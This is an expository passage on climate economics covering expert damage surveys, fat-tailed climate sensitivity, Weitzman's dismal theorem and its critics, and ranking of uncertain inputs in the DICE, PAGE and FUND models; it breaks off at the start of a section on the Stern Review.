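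Moore and colleagues also asked experts which additions to a basic DICE-like model improve the estimates. They used the answers, together with an earlier survey on discount rates, to reweight 1,823 published estimates. The reweighted mean was $283 per tonne of CO2, with a 5 to 95% range of $32 to $874. The experts judged how to build a model, but the numbers came from the literature, so the method cannot supply evidence on extreme warming that the underlying studies lack.

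### How far to trust the answers

People who answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it. Only about 9% of the researchers Pindyck contacted gave usable replies, and he worries that those with strong views were more likely to respond, or exaggerated their answers to influence policy. Howard and Sylvan compared early with late replies and adjusted for response rates among different groups, and found little change. These checks are reassuring, but they cannot reveal the opinions of people who never answered.

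The results also depend on which disciplines the experts come from. Keen (2020), in *The appallingly bad neoclassical economics of climate change*, objects that surveys diluted scientists' extreme warnings with economists' optimism. This is a fair criticism of Nordhaus's trimmed average, which dropped the natural scientists. It applies less to an average of whole distributions, which keeps the scientists' tail, although adding more economists would still reduce that tail's weight.

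Surveying many experts reduces error less than it seems to, because experts read the same papers. Some of Pindyck's respondents may have based their opinions on the models he hoped to avoid. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of 0.5, the average of 300 answers is only about as accurate as the average of two independent ones.

Experts may also be overconfident. In Nordhaus's survey, each expert gave a range that should contain the true loss with 80% probability, so about 14 of the 18 ranges should contain it. Eleven do if the true loss at 3 °C is 5%, the median answer in Howard and Sylvan's survey, but only three do if it is 8.5%, the mean answer.

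Weather forecasters learn to avoid this because they soon find out whether it rained. Nobody who estimates the damage from 5 °C of warming gets such feedback, and surveys about AI risk have the same problem. One question in the survey by Moore and colleagues had an answer they could check, though they did not intend it as a test. Respondents thought published estimates averaged $60 per tonne of CO2, but the mean in the team's own review was $132. The median was $39, so the respondents may have had a typical estimate in mind. Moore and colleagues suggest that many were unfamiliar with some of the papers that report very high costs, which would mean that even specialists can overlook the highest estimates in their own field.

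Errors can inflate the tail as well. If the true probability of a disaster is 5%, a respondent can underestimate it by at most five percentage points but overestimate it by as many as 95. Pindyck recognises that random mistakes could therefore push his average upwards.

The best argument for using judgement anyway is that a modeller cannot avoid it. Leaving a type of damage out of a model has the same effect as assuming, with certainty, that it will cost nothing. Hope included discontinuities in PAGE2002 for this reason, quoting advice that the little-known parts of a problem "must not be ignored". Zero is also an extreme choice, since none of the 18 experts in Nordhaus's survey gave it as a best guess for 6 °C of warming by 2090.

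This argument works against omission, but it does not make any particular survey result reliable. It justifies putting a wide range into the model, and perhaps several competing ranges. Some researchers whom Roughgarden and Schneider cite would go further and report groups of experts separately, rather than combine them, when they see a problem in fundamentally different ways. The choice of group makes a large difference to the carbon tax that DICE recommends. The tax was about six times the original when the damage function was based on the natural scientists' best guesses, but much closer to the original when it was based on the average best guess of all 18 experts.

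## Climate sensitivity and the weight of extreme outcomes

Researchers have far better evidence on climate sensitivity than on the damage from extreme warming. Yet for decades they could rule out low sensitivities far more firmly than high ones, in large part because of arithmetic.

### Why the upper tail is long

On its own, a doubling of CO2 would warm the planet by about 1.2 °C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and warming also melts reflective ice and changes the clouds. Suppose these feedbacks together add $f$ degrees for every degree of warming. The first 1.2 °C leads to another $1.2f$, which leads to another $1.2f^2$, and so on. As long as $f$ is below 1, climate sensitivity comes to

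$$S=\frac{1.2}{1-f}$$

This gives 2.4 °C when $f$ is 0.5, 3.4 °C when it is 0.65 and 6.0 °C when it is 0.8. The first increase of 0.15 adds 1.0 °C and the second adds 2.6 °C, so a symmetric error in the feedbacks produces a skewed error in the warming.

Roe and Bauman (2012), in *Climate sensitivity*, describe the uncertainty about $f$ with a normal distribution that has a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13. One standard deviation below the mean gives a sensitivity of 2.5 °C, and one above gives 5.5 °C. The same distribution implies a 12% chance that sensitivity exceeds 6 °C and a 4% chance that it exceeds 10 °C. (Both figures include a 0.4% chance that $f$ is 1 or more, which would mean runaway warming. Roe and Bauman say climate scientists consider this vanishingly unlikely.)

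This distribution has a fat upper tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls so slowly that they can dominate the average. Excluding runaway cases, doubling an already very high threshold only halves the chance of exceeding it. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal, that chance falls exponentially or faster as the threshold rises.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) judged that climate sensitivity was likely to be between 2 and 4.5 °C, with a best estimate of 3 °C. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, focused on the higher values the panel had not ruled out. He averaged the 95th percentiles of 22 studies behind the IPCC's range and got 7 °C. He estimated from the same studies that the chance of a sensitivity above 10 °C was about 1%.

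Weitzman then allowed for the carbon that warming would release from permafrost and other soils, which by one estimate adds 0.067 to $f$. That increase turns 7 °C of warming into 11.5 °C, and 10 °C into 22.6 °C. He settled on a 5% chance that a doubling of CO2 would eventually warm the world by more than 10 °C, and a 1% chance of more than 20 °C. He admitted that these were "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". They motivate his theorem, but the proof does not use them.

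The theorem is about consumption roughly two centuries from now, after subtracting all climate damage. Let $C$ be that consumption as a multiple of today's, and let $x=-\ln C$ measure the loss. When $x$ is 0, people consume as much as they do now, and when $x$ is 5, they consume 0.7% as much. Weitzman starts with the usual welfare function, in which the value of an extra unit of consumption (marginal utility) is $C^{-\phi}$, where $\phi$ is the elasticity of marginal utility. Marginal utility therefore equals $e^{\phi x}$, which grows exponentially with the loss.

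He then supposes that nobody knows how widely the possible losses spread. Researchers have to infer the spread from a limited number of observations, $n$, which represent past experience or scientific studies. They also have prior knowledge, of strength $k$, that makes a very large spread improbable but never impossible. If they knew the spread, and losses followed a normal distribution, the probability of extreme losses would fall fast enough to keep the average marginal utility finite. Because they don't know the spread, they must average over every possible value, which fattens the tail so that the probability density of a very large loss falls only as $x^{-(n+k)}$.

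To find expected marginal utility, Weitzman multiplies the two and adds up over all losses. Far out in the tail, the product is

$$x^{-(n+k)}\,e^{\phi x}$$

An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the product rises without limit and the sum is infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that society should give up nearly everything today to have slightly more in the worst futures.

With an elasticity of 2, the product falls until $x$ reaches 5 and then rises if $n+k$ is 10. If $n+k$ is 100, it starts to rise at 50. More evidence moves the turning point further out but never removes it. However, at $x=50$ consumption is about $2\times10^{-22}$ of today's, far less than a trillionth of a cent per person per year, and everyone would have died long before it fell that far.

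Weitzman therefore sets a floor on consumption using the value of a statistical life. This is the sum people will pay for a small cut in the risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. It is very roughly 100 times a person's annual consumption. If $\lambda$ is that multiple and the elasticity is 2, the floor is $1/(1+\lambda)$, or about 1% of today's consumption. But the end of civilisation may be much worse than one death per person, since it also removes future generations. A multiple of 1,000 would put the floor at 0.1%. Formally, the dismal theorem is that expected marginal utility grows without limit as $\lambda$ rises, however many observations researchers have.

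With the floor in place, the answer is always finite but depends heavily on $\lambda$. Suppose society faces a 0.5% risk of falling to the floor. Ignoring discounting, it should be willing to give up 33% of its consumption to remove the risk if $\lambda$ is 100, and 83% if $\lambda$ is 1,000. Economists who model AI catastrophe make the same kind of choice when they assign a finite loss to human extinction.

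Weitzman wants economists to study the worst outcomes explicitly instead of cutting them off, and to report how much the result depends on the cut-off. He does not conclude that society should spend all its income on preventing a climate catastrophe, and his theorem does not show that one is likely. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the particular mathematics.

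### Does the tail still matter if losses have a limit?

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that Weitzman's original welfare function places infinite value on avoiding zero consumption. Under that function, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might wipe out humanity, even if the chance of impact is $10^{-20}$, but real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them costs too much.

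Nordhaus also points out that the theorem does not include policy. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, their probability would not affect how much to spend. The floor on consumption answers his first objection but not this one. Climate policy should depend on how much emission cuts reduce the probability of the worst outcomes, which Weitzman's model does not address.

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, goes further, arguing that a thin tail can justify more spending than a fat one. He compares two distributions of warming, both with about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5 °C. The chance of exceeding 10 °C is 0.7% in the thin-tailed distribution and 4.1% in the fat-tailed one. He assumes that consumption falls to $1/(1+T)$ of its original level at $T$ degrees of warming, a far harsher rule than DICE uses. With an elasticity of 2 and no limit on marginal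 utility, expected marginal utility is 13 for the thin tail and infinite for the fat one.

Pindyck then assumes that marginal utility stops rising at some temperature. If it stops at 6 °C, his formulas give 11.2 for the thin tail and 9.0 for the fat tail. If it stops at 15 °C, they give 13.0 and 17.0. The thin-tailed distribution gives the higher figure in the first case because it puts more weight on moderate warming, with a 36% chance of exceeding 2 °C, compared with 23% for the fat-tailed one. This is a good argument against treating the shape of the tail as decisive. But the ranking depends on where marginal utility stops rising, which Weitzman says nobody knows.

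One way to rule out extreme outcomes is to put an upper bound on climate sensitivity. Nordhaus uses a 400,000-year record of CO2 and temperature from Antarctic ice. Because past warming also released CO2, a simple comparison of the two exaggerates the effect of CO2 on temperature and so gives an upper limit, which Nordhaus puts at about 12 °C. Weitzman had already argued that even if physics ruled out extreme temperatures, the harm at the highest possible temperatures would remain almost unlimited for practical purposes.

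Nordhaus therefore also looked at economic collapses, using data for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Suppose the chance that output falls below a fraction $c$ of its earlier level is proportional to $c^k$, where $k$ now measures how thin the tail is. He estimated $k$ at 4.2 for falls of at least about 15%, and at 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. Using $k = 3$, he concluded that expected marginal utility would be infinite only if the elasticity were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

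The evidence is less reassuring than he suggests. He says the result is finite if the elasticity is less than $k+1$, but for a cumulative probability like this one the limit is $k$. The estimate for the worst collapses therefore puts the threshold at about 2.4, within the range of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck gives for the elasticity. That estimate is also very uncertain, because the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. And a country in collapse can still trade with the rest of the world or receive aid from it, which would be impossible if the whole world collapsed.

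Roe and Bauman object on physical grounds. The deep ocean absorbs heat for centuries, and the stronger the feedbacks, the longer the climate takes to settle. This time rises roughly with the square of climate sensitivity, so if it takes 50 years at 1.5 °C, it takes 5,000 years at 15 °C. After a sudden doubling of CO2, even their most extreme case, three standard deviations above the mean, takes about 250 years to reach 6 °C of warming.

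Roe and Bauman combine these slow paths with economic growth of 2% a year and an elasticity of 3. The weight given to future losses then falls by 6% a year, even with no pure time preference. Society would pay less than 1% of its consumption to avoid the damage, although the harsher of their two damage functions destroys half of consumption at 6 °C. They conclude that assumptions about growth and damage matter more than the fat tail. But their result depends on continued growth, and further emissions would bring high temperatures sooner. They also cite the economist Antony Millner, who examined which combinations of temperature uncertainty, damage and welfare assumptions support Weitzman's conclusions.

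A large willingness to pay, even if finite, creates a problem when there are several possible catastrophes. Pindyck imagines twelve, each of which would justify spending 10% of output if it were the only one. Society cannot spend 120% of its output, so it must spend less on each. Weitzman also lists other possible catastrophes, including pandemics, asteroids, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems". He replies that other dangers are no reason to ignore the extreme outcomes of climate change.

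### Fat tails in DICE and PAGE

Ackerman, Stanton and Bueno (2010), in *Fat tails, exponents, extreme uncertainty*, tested how an ordinary climate-economy model responds to a long tail. They gave the 2007 version of DICE a skewed distribution of climate sensitivity, fitted to the IPCC's 2007 range and Weitzman's estimates, with a median of about 3 °C and a 99th percentile of about 10 °C. They also varied the damage exponent, $N$, in

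$$\text{share of output lost}=\frac{aT^N}{1+aT^N}$$

where $a$ is 0.002838. Nordhaus uses an exponent of 2, which means that the world loses half its output only at 19 °C. With an exponent of 3, this happens at about 7 °C; with 4, at 4.5 °C; and with 5, at 3.5 °C. Ackerman and his co-authors drew the exponent from a triangular distribution with a minimum of 1, a mode of 2 and a maximum of 5.

The average results stayed about the same as the number of draws rose from 1,000 to 500,000. If expected losses were infinite, they should have kept getting worse as the added runs drew more extreme values. The average of the lowest consumption reached in each run stayed at about $6,600 per person, almost the same as in standard DICE. The average time the planner took to eliminate all emissions stayed at about 180 years, compared with 200 in the standard model.

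But some of the runs behind these averages were disastrous. Consumption collapsed when the exponent was 4 or 5 and sensitivity was high. When the exponent was 2 or 3, consumption never fell below its initial level, even with a sensitivity of 10 °C. Under the best policy with an exponent of 2, the planner took two centuries to eliminate emissions if sensitivity was 3 °C and more than one century if it was 10 °C. With an exponent of 4 or 5, the planner took a century or less at 3 °C and at most 30 years at 10 °C.

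The stable averages are weak evidence against Weitzman, because this experiment could hardly have produced the infinite average he describes. In DICE's formula, welfare losses grow only as a power of temperature, and every power of a variable with the lognormal distribution used here has a finite average. The experiment is more useful as a warning about the damage exponent. Ackerman and colleagues call their own distribution for the exponent "arbitrary" and "fact-free", and say that other modellers' choices are no better founded.

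*A tale of tails* (Pycroft, Vergano and colleagues, 2011) reports a larger effect from changing the shape of the sensitivity tail in a probabilistic model. Fattening the tail raised the mean social cost of carbon by 29 to 85%, depending on how fat it was made. Changing only the tail of the damage exponent moved the mean by between −7% and +12%. The two studies measure different things. An extra tonne of CO2 can do much more harm without pushing consumption below today's level, because economic growth may still outpace the damage.

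Hope found a similarly strong response in PAGE09. When he replaced its climate inputs with those of the Stern Review, the mean carbon cost fell from $106 to $71 per tonne of CO2. The Stern inputs have a slightly lower average sensitivity (2.8 °C instead of 3.0 °C) and a slower climate response (50 years on average instead of 35). The median cost fell by the same proportion, from $51 to $34, so the change affected ordinary runs as well as extreme ones, and the drop can't be attributed to a shorter tail.

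Anthoff and Tol tested directly for an infinite mean in *Testing the Dismal Theorem* (2022). They estimated how quickly the tail of carbon costs thins out in three widely used models, because the mean is not finite if the tail thins too slowly. Results from two of the models did not support the theorem. Results from the third did at low discount rates, with most methods of estimating the tail. Such a test can show that a sample behaves as if its mean were infinite, but not that the real climate risk is infinite.

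### How the range narrowed

In 1979 a US panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney suggested that climate sensitivity lay between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. The IPCC raised the lower end to 2 °C in 2007 but returned to 1.5 °C in 2013. Wagner and Zeckhauser (2018) wrote in *Deep and persistent climate uncertainty* that the range had "stalled" for over 35 years.

Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, then produced a much narrower one.

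| Assessment | Likely range (about two chances in three) |
|---|---|
| IPCC, 2007 | 2.0 to 4.5 °C |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5 to 4.5 °C |
| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | 2.6 to 3.9 °C |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5 to 4.0 °C |

Sherwood and his co-authors used three kinds of evidence: studies of individual feedbacks, such as clouds; the warming recorded since the industrial revolution; and past climates. Each is inconclusive on its own. Recorded warming, for example, could have been fairly weak even if sensitivity is high. The best evidence against a sensitivity above 4.5 °C is how much the planet cooled in the last ice age.

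The evidence is much stronger in combination. Suppose that climate sensitivities of 3 °C and 6 °C initially seem equally plausible, and that each kind of evidence is 0.3 times as likely if the true value is 6 °C as if it is 3 °C. After one kind, the chance of 6 °C is 23%. After three independent kinds, the relative likelihood is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027, and the chance is below 3%. If all three share the same error, they count as one, and the chance stays at 23%.

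Nordhaus objected when Weitzman averaged the 95th percentiles of 22 studies of climate sensitivity. Averaging would be right only if every study relied on the same data. If one study has 10 observations and another has 10,000, averaging their upper limits discards most of the information in the larger study. The case for averaging is stronger for expert opinions on damage, because they are not independent measurements.

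The narrower range assumes that the three kinds of evidence are independent, which is also its main weakness. Sherwood and colleagues use climate models to help interpret all three, so an error in the models could affect all of them. When they varied their assumptions to allow for such problems, the likely range widened to 2.3–4.5 °C. Their main calculation gives a 5 to 95% range of 2.3–4.7 °C, but the upper end reached 5.7 °C in these tests.

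In the feedback formula, the top of the likely range corresponds to $f=0.69$, compared with 0.78 in Roe and Bauman's distribution. This modest reduction in $f$ lowers the corresponding sensitivity from 5.5 °C to 3.9 °C.

Two studies from 2025 point towards higher values. James Hansen and colleagues estimated a sensitivity of 4.5 °C, which is above the IPCC's likely range and near the top of the 5 to 95% range from 2020. Gunnar Myhre and colleagues found that climate models with low sensitivity fail to reproduce the growing imbalance that satellites have measured since 2001 between the energy Earth absorbs and emits. This finding would mainly strengthen the case against low values. The satellite record is still short, and it provides less evidence about the upper tail.

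### Where the remaining tail risk lies

Future warming would be uncertain even if climate sensitivity were known exactly, because nobody knows how much CO2 people will emit. If sensitivity is 3 °C, two doublings of CO2 eventually cause 6 °C of warming, the same as one doubling if sensitivity is 6 °C.

Slow feedbacks could add to this. Sherwood and his co-authors measure sensitivity from the climate's behaviour in the first 150 years after a sudden rise in CO2, which leaves out most of the effect of shrinking ice sheets. Their measure also leaves out the carbon released by thawing soils, which would be additional to the doubling of CO2. If this carbon adds 0.067 to $f$, as Weitzman assumed, a sensitivity of 3 °C becomes 3.6 °C and one of 4.7 °C becomes 6.4 °C. These increases are much smaller than the one from 10 °C to 22.6 °C in his example, so ruling out the highest sensitivities also limits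 this risk. It does less to limit the risk from abrupt tipping points, some of which may be crossed at moderate temperatures.

The largest gap is in the damage function. If a doubling of CO2 caused exactly 3 °C of warming, the formula in Ackerman et al. would give a loss of 2.5% of output with an exponent of 2 and 19% with an exponent of 4. At 4.7 °C, the losses would be 6% and 58%. Narrowing the range for climate sensitivity does not show which exponent is right.

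## Which uncertain inputs drive the spread in results

Better evidence on climate sensitivity reduces uncertainty about the carbon cost only to the extent that climate sensitivity contributes to it. Economists use sensitivity analysis to rank a model's inputs by how much each contributes to the spread of results. These rankings can show where more research would help, but they differ between studies. Climate sensitivity, productivity growth, the discount rate and the demand for air conditioning have each ranked first in at least one.

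### Three ways to rank inputs

In a toy model with two uncertain inputs, climate sensitivity is either low or high, and the temperature at which an ice sheet collapses is either safely high or dangerously low. Each value has a 50% chance. The carbon cost is $100 per tonne of CO2 if sensitivity is high and the collapse temperature is low, and $20 otherwise. The four equally likely results are therefore $20, $20, $20 and $100, with a mean of $40 and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1,200.

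The simplest way to find which inputs drive the spread in results is to change one at a time and hold the others at a base case. This works well when the inputs' effects add up, but it misleads when they interact, because one base case shows only part of the model's behaviour. Suppose a model has two inputs, and the cost is $100 if both take their dangerous values and $20 otherwise. If both start at their safe values, changing either one leaves the cost at $20, so neither seems to matter. If both start at their dangerous values, changing either one cuts the cost by $80.

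Which input matters most can also depend on how far each one is changed. Anderson, Borgonovo and colleagues (2014), in *Uncertainty in Climate Change Modeling*, reproduce results that Nordhaus obtained from the 2007 version of DICE by changing one input at a time, starting from a carbon cost of $28 per tonne of carbon (about $8 per tonne of CO2). Raising climate sensitivity by one standard deviation lifts the cost to $38, and doing the same to productivity growth lifts it to $36. At two standard deviations productivity growth has the larger effect ($48 against $46), but at three climate sensitivity does again ($53 against $51). Raising productivity growth by four standard deviations multiplies emissions in 2105 by more than five, but raising it by six increases them by only 29%, probably because very fast growth uses up the fossil fuels sooner.

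Regression needs no base case because it uses a Monte Carlo sample in which all the inputs vary at once. The modeller fits a straight-line equation to the runs to estimate the average change in the result when one input rises by one standard deviation. In the toy model, moving from low to high sensitivity raises the average cost from $20 to $60. One standard deviation is half that move, so it adds $20. Lowering the threshold by one standard deviation also adds $20. Regression therefore detects the effect of both inputs, but a straight line cannot reproduce the jump in cost when high sensitivity and a low threshold occur together. It predicts a cost of $0 with neither of these values, $40 with one and $80 with both, and accounts for only two-thirds of the variance.

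Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, split the whole variance into shares. The first-order index of an input $X_i$ is

$$S_i=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\left(E[Y\mid X_i]\right)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

where $Y$ is the model's result and $E[Y\mid X_i]$ is its average for a given value of the input. In the toy model the average cost is $20 with low sensitivity and $60 with high sensitivity. The variance of those two averages is 400, so climate sensitivity accounts for a third of the total on its own. The threshold accounts for another third, and the last third comes from the interaction between them. An input's total-order index adds all its interactions to its own share, which gives two-thirds for each input here. (These add up to more than one because both include the interaction.)

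A first-order index also measures how much research on an input could reduce the variance in results. In the toy model, learning the true climate sensitivity would cut the variance by a third on average. But if the sensitivity turned out to be high, the variance would rise from 1,200 to 1,600.

*Solving stochastic climate-economy models* (2024) notes that the main drawback of measuring each input's influence is the number of model runs. With 51 inputs and samples of 10,000, a standard method needs 530,000 runs. Anderson and colleagues instead calculate their measures from an ordinary Monte Carlo sample. Because variance summarizes a skewed distribution poorly, they prefer to rank inputs by how far the whole distribution of results shifts when they fix one input. Among the eight DICE inputs that Nordhaus had selected, they found that the damage coefficient, climate sensitivity and productivity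 growth had the most influence on the carbon cost. Changing one input at a time from a base case would have missed the interactions between pairs of inputs, which accounted for 42% of the variance in the carbon cost.

### The ranking in PAGE09

Hope used regression to rank the inputs of PAGE09. The table shows how much the carbon cost changes when each of the top eight inputs rises by one standard deviation.

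| Input | One standard deviation | Change, $ per tonne of CO2 |
|---|---|---|
| Transient climate response (warming after 70 years of steadily rising CO2) | 0.4 °C | +67 |
| Pure time preference | 0.4 percentage points a year | −40 |
| Elasticity of marginal utility | 0.3 | −31 |
| Feedback response time | 11 years | +26 |
| Random draw that decides whether a discontinuity happens | 0.28 | −18 |
| Indirect effect of sulphate pollution (higher means less cooling) | 0.16 watts per square metre | +17 |
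| Exponent for non-economic damage | 0.3 | +16 |
| Weight on non-economic damage | 0.2% of output | +13 |

A slower climate response raises the cost, even though it delays the damage. For a given amount of warming after 70 years, a slower climate has more warming still to come, so its climate sensitivity in PAGE09 is higher. The random draw has a negative sign because a higher draw makes a discontinuity less likely.

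These figures are least reliable when inputs are far from their average values. By these figures, the Stern Review's low values for time preference and the elasticity would raise the mean cost from $106 to a little over $220 per tonne of CO2. When Hope ran the model with those values, he got $291.

The regression also leaves most of the variance unexplained. If the inputs are independent, squaring each figure in the table and dividing by the variance of the carbon cost gives that input's share of the variance. The transient climate response accounts for about 6%, and all eight inputs together for about 12%. The regression explains so little because most of the variance comes from the 1% of runs with the highest carbon costs. Hope's standard deviations with and without these runs ($270 and $111) imply that they contribute more than four-fifths of the variance, compared with a fifth of the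 mean. Most of these runs result from discontinuities that depend on a combination of inputs, which a linear regression captures badly, so the ranking is a weak guide to what produces the extremes.

### Temperature, carbon cost and policy

The input that contributes most to the spread can differ between temperature and economic output. In *Uncertainty, Climate Change and the Global Economy*, von Below and Persson (2008) ran a regional version of DICE 10,001 times without new climate policy. Climate sensitivity accounted for 76% of the variance in warming by 2105. When they fixed it at its mean, the range containing 99% of the results narrowed from 3.9 °C to 1.8 °C. Productivity growth accounted for 57% of the variance in world output.

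Anderson and colleagues compared several outputs in a single experiment. They let all 51 inputs of DICE vary by up to 10% in either direction. This is how five of the inputs ranked:

| Input | Carbon cost, 2005 | Temperature, 2105 | Best carbon tax, 2015 | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent on capital in the output equation | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Damage exponent | 2 | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| Climate sensitivity | 3 | 2 | 5 | 14 |
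| Elasticity of marginal utility | 4 | 19 | 4 | 1 |
| Initial productivity | 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The elasticity of marginal utility ranks first among the uncertain inputs driving the spread in welfare, but nineteenth for temperature. It changes the value of consumption directly but affects warming only through the planner's choices about saving and emission cuts.

Which input matters most also depends on the date. Bauer, Proistosescu and Wagner (2023), in *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset*, calculated the best path for the carbon price while varying the discount rate, risk aversion and the growth of clean technology. Discounting caused most of the uncertainty about the price in the near term, and technological growth caused most of it later. Discounting remained the main source of uncertainty about warming for much longer, because later spending cannot easily undo the warming caused by early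 inaction. *Identifying parametric controls and dependencies in integrated assessment models*, a Sobol analysis of DICE, also found that the ranking of inputs changes over time and differs between emission policies and measures of cost.

### Ranges and omissions

A ranking of uncertain inputs depends on both how strongly the model responds to each input and how widely the modeller lets that input vary. This probably explains much of the conflict between von Below and Persson's results and those of the largest comparison of models.

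Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, varied productivity growth, population growth and climate sensitivity in six models, including DICE and FUND. Each modelling team ran 125 combinations of these inputs, and the researchers fitted smooth equations to the results so that they could make a million draws with little computation. They then widened each input's distribution to see how the spread of results changed. A 1% increase in the standard deviation of productivity growth raised the standard deviation of temperature in 2100 by 0.57%, compared with 0.39% for climate sensitivity. The same increases raised the standard deviation of climate damage by 1.60% for productivity growth and 0.09% for climate sensitivity.

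Productivity growth therefore contributed more than climate sensitivity even to the spread in temperature. But Gillingham and colleagues had used a survey of growth experts to set its standard deviation at 1.12 percentage points a year. Growth that much faster until 2100 would make the average person about 2.7 times as rich as they would otherwise be. In their results, world output in 2100 was 28 times as high at the 99th percentile as at the 1st, whereas nearly all of von Below and Persson's draws for 2105 lay within a factor of about five. Von Below and Persson also gave climate sensitivity a long upper tail, with a mean of 3.7 °C.

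Equal percentage ranges do not solve this problem, because they treat all the inputs as equally well known. Varying everything by 10% confines climate sensitivity to about 2.7–3.3 °C and the damage exponent to 1.8–2.2, although Ackerman and his co-authors thought the damage exponent could be anything from 1 to 5. Economists can estimate the exponent on capital from national accounts, so its first place for the carbon cost reflects how strongly DICE responds to it rather than major uncertainty about its real value. Testing many inputs is still useful, since a modeller can't discover the importance of one that is left out. In the experiment with 51 inputs, none of the eight that Nordhaus had selected came first for any output, and Anderson and colleagues conclude that his selection would have misdirected research. Miftakhova (2020), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Optimal Climate Policies*,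 likewise argues that only a comprehensive analysis gives a trustworthy picture.

Anderson and colleagues got consistent results with ranges of 5% and 20%, but each test applied the same percentage to every input. Even 20% is narrow for climate sensitivity. *gsaot* (2025), which demonstrates a software package on the climate equations of DICE, varies it by 20% in each direction, from 2.48 to 3.72 °C. That is slightly narrower than the range that the IPCC gives only about a two-in-three chance of containing the true value. A better test is to repeat the ranking with several plausible sets of distributions, as *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) does for DICE.

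A study's ranking of uncertain inputs omits any that it holds fixed. Gillingham and colleagues did not vary damage, because half of their models lack a damage function, so differences over damage appeared as differences between models. The standard deviation of the models' averages was 26% of the total standard deviation for temperature in 2100 and 80% for the carbon cost, or 7% and 64% of the variance. Only three models calculated the carbon cost, with medians for 2020 of $18 per tonne of CO2 in DICE, $15 in WITCH and $2 in FUND, so the 64% is rough and depends heavily on FUND's much lower damage.

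*The Uncertainty about the Social Cost of Carbon* (Anthoff and Tol, 2011) ranks the uncertain inputs to the FUND model. It keeps discounting out of the ranking by repeating the analysis for nine combinations of time preference and the elasticity of marginal utility. The most important input was the exponent that determines how fast demand for cooling energy rises with temperature, followed by climate sensitivity. FUND models cooling separately, and there is little evidence on how people will use air conditioning in a hotter world. The importance of each input changed with the discounting assumptions, because some inputs mainly affect early damage and others late damage.

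Smith, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2023), in *Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon*, isolated the climate instead. They joined DICE to a more realistic climate model and ran it with 1,001 sets of climate inputs that fit past observations. Using three different discounting assumptions, they got these carbon costs for 2023:

| Scenario | Discount rate | Median, $ per tonne of CO2 | 5 to 95% range |
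|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DICE preferences | 3.1% | 26 | 15 to 44 |
| Well below 2 °C | 1.4% | 439 | 237 to 934 |
| 1.5 °C with overshoot | 0.6% | 1,759 | 821 to 4,434 |

Climate uncertainty alone spreads the cost by a factor of about three in the first scenario and five in the last. The spread probably grows because a lower discount rate gives more weight to the distant future, when the possible climates differ most. But the median cost rises almost 70-fold from the first scenario to the last. If a study drew discount rates from this whole range, discounting would account for most of the spread in its results. The range does not measure how uncertain economists are about the right rate, however, because Smith and colleagues chose the two lower rates to meet temperature targets.

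Discounting also may not belong in the same ranking, because observations can narrow the range for climate sensitivity but cannot settle how much weight future people deserve. Anthoff and Tol's approach of repeating the ranking for each set of values is more useful for choosing research projects than drawing those values at random.

Correlations between inputs also make it hard to divide the spread among them. In the 1.5 °C scenario, the carbon cost has a correlation of 0.74 with climate sensitivity and −0.59 with the present effect of aerosols, the airborne particles that cool the planet. Squaring these gives apparent shares of 55% and 35% of the variation. But the two inputs are related, because if aerosols have offset a lot of warming, greenhouse gases must have a stronger effect than the temperature record suggests. Adding the shares would therefore count some of the same variation twice.

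### What moves the mean

An input can widen the spread of results without changing their average. If the carbon cost rises linearly with an input, a wider symmetric range for that input adds as many low results as high ones. Conversely, an assumption that is the same in every run adds nothing to the spread, even if it changes the average a lot.

Two of the most important assumptions in PAGE09 are of this kind, and neither appears in Hope's ranking. Valuing damage from the point of view of an average EU citizen, instead of an average world citizen, multiplies the mean carbon cost by 4.3. In the older PAGE2002, replacing the Stern Review's scenario for growth, population and emissions with the one later used in PAGE09 divides the mean by 2.5, mainly because the later scenario has a world population of 7 billion in 2100 instead of 14 billion.

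Hope also removed each type of damage in turn. Removing discontinuities lowers the mean from $106 to $79 per tonne of CO2, and removing ordinary economic damage lowers it almost as much, to $80. Yet the random draw for discontinuities ranks only fifth among the inputs. Removing non-economic damage, such as harm to health and ecosystems, lowers the mean to $62, although the two inputs for such damage rank seventh and eighth.

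Adaptation is also missing from the ranking, because Hope treats it as a policy choice and gives it a single value. The mean is $83 with the Stern Review's more optimistic assumptions about adaptation and $127 with no adaptation.

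## The Stern Review dispute over risk and discounting

Two fixed assumptions, about pure time preference and the elasticity of marginal utility, caused the best-known dispute in climate economics. In 2006 Nicholas Stern, then head of the British government's economics service, published a review that put the cost of unchecked climate change at 5 to 20% of world consumption, "now and forever". His team drew 31 of the inputs to the PAGE2002 model at random but gave each of these two parameters a single value. Most earlier studies had recommended small emission cuts at first and larger ones later, but Stern wanted deep cuts immediately, at a cost of about 1% of world output a year. Critics attributed the difference to his discount rate. His colleagues replied that his treatment of risk mattered just as much.

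### How damage in 2200 became a loss "now and forever"

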